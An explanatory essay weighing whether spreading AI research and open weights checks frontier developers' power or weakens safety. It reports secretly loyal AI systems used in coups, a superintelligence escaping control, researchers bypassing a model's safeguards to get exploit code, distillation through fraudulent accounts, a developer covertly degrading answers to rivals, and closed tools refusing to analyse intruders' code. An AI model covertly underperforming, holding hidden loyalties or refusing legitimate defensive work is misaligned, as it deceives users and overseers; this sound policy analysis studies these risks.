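# Spreading AI research as a check on the power of frontier developers

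## How AI research spreads and what concentrated power means

A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI systems. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of its yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. United Nations University's account of the index puts industry's share of that year's notable models above 90%. People disagree about what should happen to the knowledge inside these companies. Some argue that published research, downloadable models and university work stop a few firms from monopolising advanced AI, because they let other developers follow closely behind. Others worry that the same openness gives dangerous capability to people who take less care with it.

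A *frontier leader* is a developer whose best model, released or not, is at or near the highest capability in the world. Unreleased models count because companies use some of them internally. A *follower* reaches a given capability later, often using ideas that leaders published or leaked. The *capability gap* is the distance between the two, which analysts express in months or in points on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *Diffusion* is the spread of research ideas, code, models or skills from the people who made them to others.

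### What a frontier developer needs

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called *weights* or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers feed text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, and an automated training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Pre-training, the first stage, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

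AI development requires four inputs. Algorithms are the methods: the network's design, the training procedure and the many adjustments that make a long training run succeed. Data is the material the model learns from. Compute is the processing power developers use to train models, run them and do experiments. The fourth input is skilled staff, who combine the other three.

These inputs differ greatly in how easily they pass from one developer to another. Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents someone else's, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A chip is both rival and excludable, since two firms cannot use the same processing power at the same moment and whoever holds the chip can disconnect an unwanted user. A published algorithm is neither, since, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, anyone who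 has downloaded a paper can copy and share it at almost no cost, even after the original host takes it down. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. The same paper rates excludability as high for compute, medium for data, talent and finished models, and low for algorithms.

However, research that is free to copy still takes work to use, and someone has to pay for the chips. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observes that competitors need time and effort to implement even a freely published idea, so its originator may still enjoy a short monopoly. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, adds that researchers often struggle to reproduce a result from the paper alone, because so much depends on the hardware and on how the settings are tuned.

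The cost of matching an existing model falls over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing costs. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Better algorithms account for part of such declines and better hardware for the rest, and developers behind the frontier benefit from better hardware even if no one publishes new ideas.

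### Five channels of diffusion

Knowledge and capability leave a frontier leader by five main routes.

| Channel | What it carries | What the recipient must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Ideas and results | Code, data, compute and the skill to make the method work |
| Code | A working version of a method | Data and compute |
| Open weights | The finished model | Enough compute to run it |
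| Model outputs used for distillation | Part of a stronger model's skill, in the form of its answers | A weaker model to train, and a way to query the stronger one |
| Staff who change employer | Know-how, much of it unwritten | Compute, data and colleagues |

AI developers once shared papers and code freely. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, partly because talented people preferred employers who let them publish and build a reputation. Leading developers have since become much less open. According to United Nations University, developers now withhold the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief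 science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of how well its models predict text during pre-training and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

Anthropic's dealings with an outside evaluator show how much leading developers value secrecy. The company gave METR access to internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential material might help its competitors move faster. This suggests the company thinks its ideas would be useful even to firms without its chips and staff.

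An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall it once it is released, because people who have saved the file keep it even if hosting sites delete their copies. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", which is usually wrong, since most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data. Some also attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models.

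*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which cheaply transfers some of the teacher's capability. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones for customers, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Distillation lets a follower learn from a model whose weights the owner never released, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a teacher. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six China-based firms, including these three,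 of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory says that such firms develop their models much faster and more cheaply as a result.

Research has always spread through people, and Bostrom counts the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread. Researchers who leave also remember failed experiments that were never published. Far fewer are now moving to the United States, which has the largest group of leading AI companies. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, though more of them still live there than in any other country.

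AI could also spread through theft of model weights. Stolen weights would have the same effect as open weights, but without a licence or prior testing for public release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Ideas, weights and access

Bostrom describes openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer could, for instance, publish its safety methods and keep its training code secret. Much confusion about openness comes from treating it as one thing. Krakovna separates technical information (papers, data, code) from strategic information, such as a developer's goals, its forecasts and the membership of its ethics board. Disclosing goals does little to help a competitor build anything.

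When a developer shares its technical work, it matters whether it shares an idea, a set of weights or access to a service. Suppose a developer finds a training method that makes models very good at spotting security flaws in software. If it publishes the method, the readers who gain most are those who already have chips, data and a competent team, and they need months of work to use it. If it releases the weights, anyone who can rent a suitable computer can use that capability the same day. Users can also retrain the model to remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, and the developer will not know.

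The developer could instead keep the weights on its own machines and let outsiders use or study the model through a controlled service. This is called *structured access*. The provider can check who the users are, block some requests, fix a fault for everyone at once and close accounts. Access can range from a chat window to a service that lets customers fine-tune the model for their own purposes. The provider's control is never complete, because any answer could be used for distillation, but it is far greater than the control that remains once people have downloaded the weights.

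### Three kinds of concentrated power

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. In the AI debate, *power concentration* covers several different problems in which a few people, firms or states can impose their decisions on everyone else because they control advanced AI.

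Market power is the most familiar form of concentrated power. A firm has it when customers lack a good alternative, so the firm can dictate prices and terms. Market power could become far more concentrated than it is today. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, written for people choosing a career, notes that no company currently earns as much as 1% of GDP. A developer can also have market power while making its systems widely available. Stead and Hobbs describe one that offers its systems to nearly everyone and still captures almost all of the economic benefit.

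Political or military power is control over a government or the means of force. Rulers have always depended on officers, officials and police, any of whom may refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken that check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a dictator whose drones and robots are totally loyal. It also considers possible takeovers of an automated army by foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build it, or politicians already in office. 80,000 Hours adds the possibility of secret loyalties, where someone trains an AI system to serve a person or small group while it appears to work as intended.

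Control over the long-run future is the most speculative kind of concentrated power and has the highest stakes. A small group makes all the important decisions, and the arrangement sustains itself. Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a few actors severely disempower a majority and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. In one route they describe, machines do the work, fight the wars and enforce the laws, so most people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

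Bostrom's term *singleton* means a world order with one coordinated decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a clique or a broad institution through which many people shape the future. Someone can therefore oppose capture by a small group and still hope for a singleton, believing it could solve global coordination problems that competing powers could not.

One kind of power can lead to another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm that dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to. This progression isn't automatic, and 80,000 Hours concedes that a group that had seized one institution might still be far from deciding everything that matters. A remedy for one kind of power may also not work against another. For example, a cheap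 rival product weakens a firm's hold on its customers but may do nothing about who commands an automated army.

### Who receives the research, and what "less cautious" means

Rival firms and states already have chips and researchers, so an idea alone may be enough to help them. Model weights also help them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that adapting an open model takes far less compute than training one, which could weaken American export controls on chips.

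An idea that reaches a developer that releases open-weight models may reach everybody some months later in a finished model. The Chinese firms DeepSeek and Alibaba are prominent examples of such developers, and both compete with American companies. A leading developer can also release open-weight models, as OpenAI did with two in August 2025.

Universities seldom have the compute to build a leading system from scratch, but open weights and detailed papers let their researchers inspect models, look for flaws and adapt them to neglected uses, such as minority languages. CSET warns that many such users will still lack the data and compute to experiment at scale. Universities check developers' power mainly through independent scrutiny and the people they train, and they generally do not offer customers a rival product.

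*Caution* is how much a developer tests for danger, applies safeguards and holds back when tests go badly. Bostrom imagines a team that has a working system but needs six more months to make it controllable. A competitor that skips those months is less cautious, whatever its intentions. The leading developer is not necessarily cautious either, since it may be ahead because it skipped the tests. Malicious users are a separate problem, because they can strip the safeguards from a careful developer's open model and use it to do harm.

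How much damage follows depends partly on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once it is widely available. A tool that finds software flaws, for example, helps both engineers trying to fix them and intruders trying to exploit them. The damage also depends on *marginal risk*, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues caution that increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up to a large one.

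Suppose a frontier leader publishes a method that halves the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. A rival catches up a little, customers gain an alternative, and a university can afford experiments it couldn't before. But the method also reaches a developer that skips its safety tests, and another that will release its next model in a form nobody can recall. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. Publishing can distribute power more evenly and spread danger at the same time, so whoever decides whether to publish has to ask how much of each it will do, and for whom.

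## The case for spreading research to limit the leaders' power

In December 2015 Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory. The reason Musk gave at the time, quoted in Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness, was that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, because then no one person or small group would have an AI superpower. The reasoning resembles the case for dividing authority in a constitution, which is that people don't have to be trustworthy if none of them is strong enough to prevail alone.

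OpenAI later changed its mind, saying in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness", according to an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute. The essay supports OpenAI's original view. It treats central control of a powerful technology as a fundamental risk that policy debates often ignore, and proposes that governments pursue decentralisation as deliberately as they pursue antitrust.

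By 2023 some people wanted governments to license powerful models and monitor the people who build them. Howard (2023), a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning for free, replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing and surveillance would probably fail or backfire. He worries that such rules would concentrate power and could undo some of what society gained from the Enlightenment. A licence lets a few organisations build something and forbids everyone else, so the public comes to depend on the licence-holders and the officials who choose them. Howard grants that AI might transform society for ill, but he thinks society also has to be able to defend itself, and that it is hard to restrict the technology without weakening that ability.

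The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) develop the position furthest in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and reject the idea that superintelligence is approaching. They compare two policies. *Nonproliferation* limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences or bans on open weights. *Resilience* means preparing society to absorb shocks, on the assumption that they will come. For example, an email filter catches a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

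Critics of nonproliferation raise two practical objections. The first is that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would have to enforce the policy ever more harshly to get the same result. The second is that the policy is brittle, because a society that relied on keeping capable models scarce would have few other defences ready if someone leaked a model's weights or an adversary trained its own.

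Narayanan and Kapoor also question the legitimacy of state restrictions based on estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is. They think nobody can put a meaningful probability on one, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Such restrictions therefore limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable citizens may reject, so whoever wants them bears the burden of proof. However, the same doubt applies to forecasts of extreme power concentration, because there is no record of past AI-enabled dictatorships to count either.

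They acknowledge that their advice depends on their forecast. They write that open releases would help society govern a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend promoting such releases cautiously and being ready to change course.

A follow-up paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. They estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most, so restrictions would delay the spread of frontier capabilities by only that long. But they attribute the short gap to open-weight models and to the paid access that leading companies sell widely, and the gap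 might grow if a government stopped both. They recognise that real enforcement would require stopping both, and they object to how much control over research this would give the state.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026 much of the technology industry publicly defended open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the performance of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports suggested that some American officials wanted to stop companies in the United States from using such models. On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

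The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that closed models are not inherently safe either. Intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a whole economy runs on a few closed models, each becomes a *single point of failure*, a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point using the example of the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

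This argument supports variety more than openness. If most users download the same open model, they share its flaws, and its developer cannot patch every copy. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). A flaw in the original models could have passed into many of them. Open weights do remove one point of failure, since the developer cannot switch off copies that other people hold.

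The letter also defends distillation as an ordinary way to improve models, and distillation helps followers stay close to the leaders. The letter accepts that the law should deal with unlawful extraction from closed models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter within days. By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban, but he doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

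Most signatories stand to gain from what they recommend. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that run downloaded models, and Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out computers. Mistral releases open-weight models, and many of the smaller firms build products on models that other companies trained, so they benefit when those models get cheaper. Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, reported that the two firms were warning Washington about powerful open weights. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, worried that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. OpenAI signed the letter within a week of that report. A company's signature, or Anthropic's refusal to sign, is therefore only weak evidence about whether the argument is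 right.

### How diffusion could hold a leader back

Customers are harder to exploit when they can leave their supplier. The supplier of a closed model sets its price and rules, decides when to replace it and can close a customer's account. A firm that runs a downloaded model avoids that control. The commentary in AI Frontiers uses the term "digital feudalism" for the alternative, in which small businesses and public agencies automate their work but have to rent the tools from a handful of companies. Leaving still costs money, because the firm needs hardware and competent staff and must test the new model on its own tasks. A downloaded model also stays as it was when it was released, and, as the commentary acknowledges, companies may give away expensive frontier models only for a time.

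Being able to leave closed AI services matters most to people whose own government threatens them. Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, imagines a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who needs AI to plan the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her queries, and a government can request them or a spy can steal them. A model running on her own laptop doesn't send her queries to anyone. It may also be her only option, since closed services generally require a card from a trusted bank, which Gladstein says excludes billions of people.

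Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has equipped dozens of activists with AI assistants in the past year. They have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. His evidence is mostly his own observations, and it leaves out how the same downloads help the police. But his argument has an advantage over most others for open weights, because the activist's model only has to be private and good enough to help, not close to the frontier.

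Rivals limit what a leader can charge. Suppose a leader's model would save a hospital $10 million a year. If the hospital has no alternative, the leader can charge almost all of that. But if a follower uses published research to build a model that would save the hospital $8 million, and sells it for $1 million, the hospital would keep $7 million by choosing the follower, so the leader can't charge more than $3 million. If the follower's model saved only $4 million at the same price, the leader could charge up to $7 million. A follower can therefore restrain a leader's prices without matching its model, but the restraint weakens as the difference in usefulness grows.

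The same pressure applies to terms other than price. Anthropic required customers of its Claude Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The company acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy carried "real costs" with customers. Customers who object have bargaining power only if another supplier offers something comparable on better terms.

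Musk was originally concerned with defence. If an attacker has a powerful model, the people under threat need one too. Narayanan and Kapoor think that access to such models usually favours defenders in cybersecurity, because they can search their own systems for flaws and repair them first. Google, for instance, added language models to its fuzzing tools, which find faults by feeding a program many unusual inputs. A model that refuses to look for bugs is useless for this work, while a determined attacker can train their own tool.

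Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated testing tools called fuzzers, which anyone could download, have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match. The world adapted, though not painlessly. For a brief period in the internet's history, attackers had the upper hand, and fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and giving them a model does little good unless somebody also installs the fixes.

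Outsiders can also check a leader's claims, such as that its model is safe. Researchers who can use a model only through the company's service depend on the company for access and cannot see inside the model. With the weights, they can examine its internal workings and repeat a test on an unaltered copy. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies know how to build leading models, only their employees will have the deep access needed for safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

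Konwinski (2026), a co-founder of the software company Databricks, bases his case on this kind of scrutiny in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He takes the danger of AI-assisted weapons seriously and does not defend openness at all costs. But he thinks safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, where many people can challenge an assumption and find the mistake. He fears a "permissioned frontier" that scientists can reach only by joining a secretive company. To avoid this, he proposes a research commons in which universities, public funders and companies pool money, talent and frontier-scale compute. He accepts that it would never match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes scarcity would push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook.

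Outsiders who study an open model thoroughly can find flaws in it, and perhaps in others like it, but that study cannot establish what a leader's unreleased system does. To dispute the leader's claims about that system, they need access to it or enough knowledge of its methods to build something similar. Detailed papers and independent university researchers may help more with this than another downloadable model.

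### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

The gravest version of the argument is that a group could use AI to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in April 2025, considers AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It concludes that a small group or even one person could use such AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. The people most likely to try are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

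Two of the three risk factors that Forethought identifies concern the loyalty of AI systems. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader, which would leave no soldier or official able to refuse that leader's orders. The second is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation would pass that loyalty on until such systems worked inside the army.

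The third factor, exclusive access, is the most relevant to spreading research. Once AI is better than people at AI research, the leading project may improve its methods much faster than its rivals and pull far ahead. Its executives, or officials who oversee it, could then keep the best systems for themselves, citing security. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. A handful of people could use those copies to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a political campaign, with no human staff to expose them. They might not need to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

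Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse. A president could ask the AI how to get loyal machines into the army, and a chief executive could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find.

Diffusion would help against some of these dangers more than others. If a legislature, a court and several rival companies have systems almost as good as the leader's, the leader loses the advantage of surprise, and auditors have a better chance of detecting a secret loyalty. Diffusion would help much less against a president who already commands loyal robots, because protesters with a capable chatbot still have no way to stop them. Musk hoped that everyone would have AI, but people's power would also depend on how much compute they had to run it. A newspaper that downloads the leader's model and runs ten copies does not have the power of a company that runs ten million.

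Forethought considers the danger significantly greater with only one leading project, but still serious with several equally capable ones. Its own remedy is to share capabilities with several independent institutions, which does not require publishing weights. All three risk factors depend on AI being much more advanced than the systems of April 2025.

### Anthropic's covert limits on rival developers

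Two events in June 2026 tested the argument in practice. Both involved a model that Anthropic released on 9 June in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners, mainly for defensive cybersecurity.

The first dispute began with a passage in the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its tests and safeguards. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording. The company had decided to limit Fable's effectiveness when users asked for help with developing frontier language models, for example with the systems that coordinate a large training run or with the design of AI chips. Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the new limits would be hidden from users. When Fable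 detected a request about weapons or hacking, it openly handed the request to a weaker model. For requests about frontier model development, Anthropic would secretly make the answers less useful, for instance by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers and developers objected within hours (Fortune, 2026). On 11 June Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". In the explanation Willison reproduced, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, and that an invisible one had let it release Fable quickly and with few false alarms. From then on, flagged requests would go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

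Anthropic disclosed the restriction but kept it in place. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that Fable might speed up other developers whose systems pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep rivals from using its model this way, whether for safety or competitive reasons, and criticizes only the concealment. Konwinski objects to the restriction itself because he thinks Anthropic was wrong to assume "the decision was theirs to make".

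The episode is good evidence that a leader can be tempted to use its control over a service against followers, and that it has the technical means to do so secretly. A developer cannot do this to a model that a rival has already downloaded, although it could train a weakness into the model before release. The evidence that diffusion restrained Anthropic is much weaker. Critics learned of the plan from the company's own system card, and nothing in the record shows that customers left or that a competing model forced the change. Public criticism led Anthropic to make the limits visible but not to remove them.

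### The order that switched off Fable 5

The next day, 12 June, Anthropic said it had received an export control directive from the American government. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (2026) that the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

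The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic repeated the work with weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also causes harmless requests to be refused more often.

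The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, nineteen days after it became unavailable. By then Anthropic had committed to giving designated officials early access to its most capable models, assigning staff to help test them and setting aside compute for government research. Some of these commitments continued earlier cooperation.

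According to The Next Web, Anthropic made the same argument as the July letter when it complained that the government was withdrawing a model although others offered the same capability. About 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders. But as The Next Web acknowledges, Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, while the July signatories were defending models that nobody can withdraw.

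The shutdown shows the danger of a single point of failure. After one letter from one government, users everywhere lost access to a leading model within hours, and none of them could appeal or keep a copy. Competition among American companies offers limited protection, because the same government can give orders to all of them. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Such an order would not have reached an open-weight model or a supplier in another country.

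But Fable's customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, and the disruption lasted less than three weeks. Whether the shutdown supports the case for open weights also depends on whether the government's fear was justified. If the flaw had been as serious as officials apparently believed, it would have been valuable to be able to withdraw the model, which nobody could have done with open weights.

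Developers behind the frontier quickly took advantage of the order. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, launched its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. When intruders later broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, closed American tools refused to analyse the attackers' code. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 was used instead and analysed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

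## The case for leaving the lead with a few cautious developers

When the American government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5, customers could turn to rival models. They could have done the same if Anthropic had stopped voluntarily after poor safety test results. Close competitors protect customers from the leader's decisions, but one of those decisions might be to wait until a system is safe.

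The main argument against openness is Bostrom's, and it concerns two problems that very advanced AI would raise. The *control problem* is how to make a system do what its designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people or institutions that command such a system to use it for the common good. Openness helps with the political problem because it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he thinks it makes the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together. He is writing about AI at or above human level, so his arguments have less force for weaker systems.

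### What a lead can buy

If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in data and compute, so more of them end up near the frontier and the leader's margin shrinks.

A leader with a small margin may be unable to pause. Some safety work may have to wait until a system exists, because the method of control depends on how that system works. A team might need six months to make a finished system controllable. If its nearest rival is nine months behind, the team can do this work and still finish three months ahead. But a rival that is only two months behind and skips the safety work will finish four months before the team. The less careful developer will then have the lead, and perhaps the team's influence over what happens next.

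The leader may also be unable to accept a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could put up with that for a while and use the time to find a safety method that slows the system less, or to get other developers to agree never to launch the unsafe version. If a rival is close behind, customers and armies can choose the faster system.

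OpenAI's experience in 2026 offers a partial test of both claims. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began to monitor its models much more closely, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI paused while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Anthropic had said only days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

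Anthropic later slowed down too. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, and would wait longer if it had not met its safety standards by then. OpenAI said on the same day that its September pause had hurt its competitive position.

A leader with close rivals can still pause for some weeks, but nobody has yet shown that one could pause for six months. Similarly, a safety measure that needs a fifth more computing is a small burden compared with one that makes a system run a hundred times slower. The case for leaving the lead with a few cautious developers gets stronger as safety takes more time and computing, and no one knows how much it will take for much more capable systems.

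In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" limits what the companies can do alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, though both would do better by cooperating. But much of this pressure comes from competition among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all keep their best models closed. Secrecy gives a leading developer time to pause only if it keeps that developer well ahead of every rival, or keeps the rivals few enough that they can agree to stop together.

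Bostrom also considers whether developers could be open early and secretive later. If dangerous AI is far off, whatever they publish now will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so publishing it does little harm. The assumption that dangerous AI is far off was easier to believe in 2017 than after August 2026, when OpenAI held back a training run because of what its next model might be able to do. Bostrom himself points out another weakness. If a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness now doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI later.

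### One careless developer among many

If enough teams have nearly the best technology, Bostrom expects at least one of them to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Suppose each of *n* capable developers independently skips its safeguards with probability *p*. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, that chance is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty.

| Chance that each developer skips safeguards | 3 developers | 10 developers | 20 developers |
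|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |

The developers' caution matters as much as their number. Three developers who each have a 20% chance of skipping safeguards are more likely to include one that does so than twenty who each have a 1% chance. Keeping the group small helps only if its members are about as careful as the developers left out.

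The formula also assumes that developers make their decisions independently, but their decisions are linked because they hire from the same pool of people, answer to some of the same governments and feel the same commercial pressure. Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance of skipping safeguards in calm years and a 9% chance in years of intense racing, and that the two kinds of year are equally common. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of twenty developers skips them falls from 64% to about 52%. In the extreme case, where all twenty always make the same choice, it falls to 5%, but all twenty would then skip safeguards at once.

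Developers also react to each other. If one skips its tests and gains customers, others may follow. This raises the number of careless developers, but not the chance that somebody goes first. A crowded field may also make every developer less careful from the start. If competition among twenty developers doubled each one's chance of skipping safeguards to 10%, the chance that at least one would skip them would rise to 88%.

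How much harm one careless developer can do depends on what it builds. One may be enough for catastrophe if it builds a superintelligence that could escape control, which is the case Bostrom has in mind. A careless developer that builds a somewhat better chatbot mostly harms its own users. If a developer reaches a capability a year after the leader, other people may also have prepared for it by then.

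Large groups also find it harder to agree on rules. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* warns that as developers multiply, it becomes less feasible to control which systems they build and how those systems spread. But the paper concludes from this that societies should put more effort into adapting to AI they cannot keep out.

### Why someone might want a singleton

Even if every developer were careful, some technologies might be too dangerous for many people to hold. Bostrom imagines biotechnology making it cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection remains prohibitively expensive. In a world with many independent powers, he expects somebody to release it eventually, perhaps by accident, in a war, during a blackmail attempt or because they want the destruction. Each additional holder makes this more likely. Threats of retaliation would do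 little to prevent an accident or stop someone who wants everyone to die.

The technology might equally be a cyberweapon, a drone or something only a superintelligent AI would invent. Nobody can rule out that one of them will favour attack this strongly. A singleton, meaning a single coordinated authority with the final say, could stop anyone from building it.

A singleton can answer to a few people or to many. If one company's board controlled all advanced AI and used it to rule, the world would have a singleton, and a small group would have taken control of the future. An elected world body with exclusive authority over engineered pathogens could also be a singleton, but billions of people would have a say in it. A world of forty dictators, each with a private AI, would have no singleton, although small groups would rule everywhere. Bostrom thinks openness makes both control by a small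 group and a singleton less likely. He welcomes the lower chance of small-group control but fears that the lower chance of a singleton could be catastrophic.

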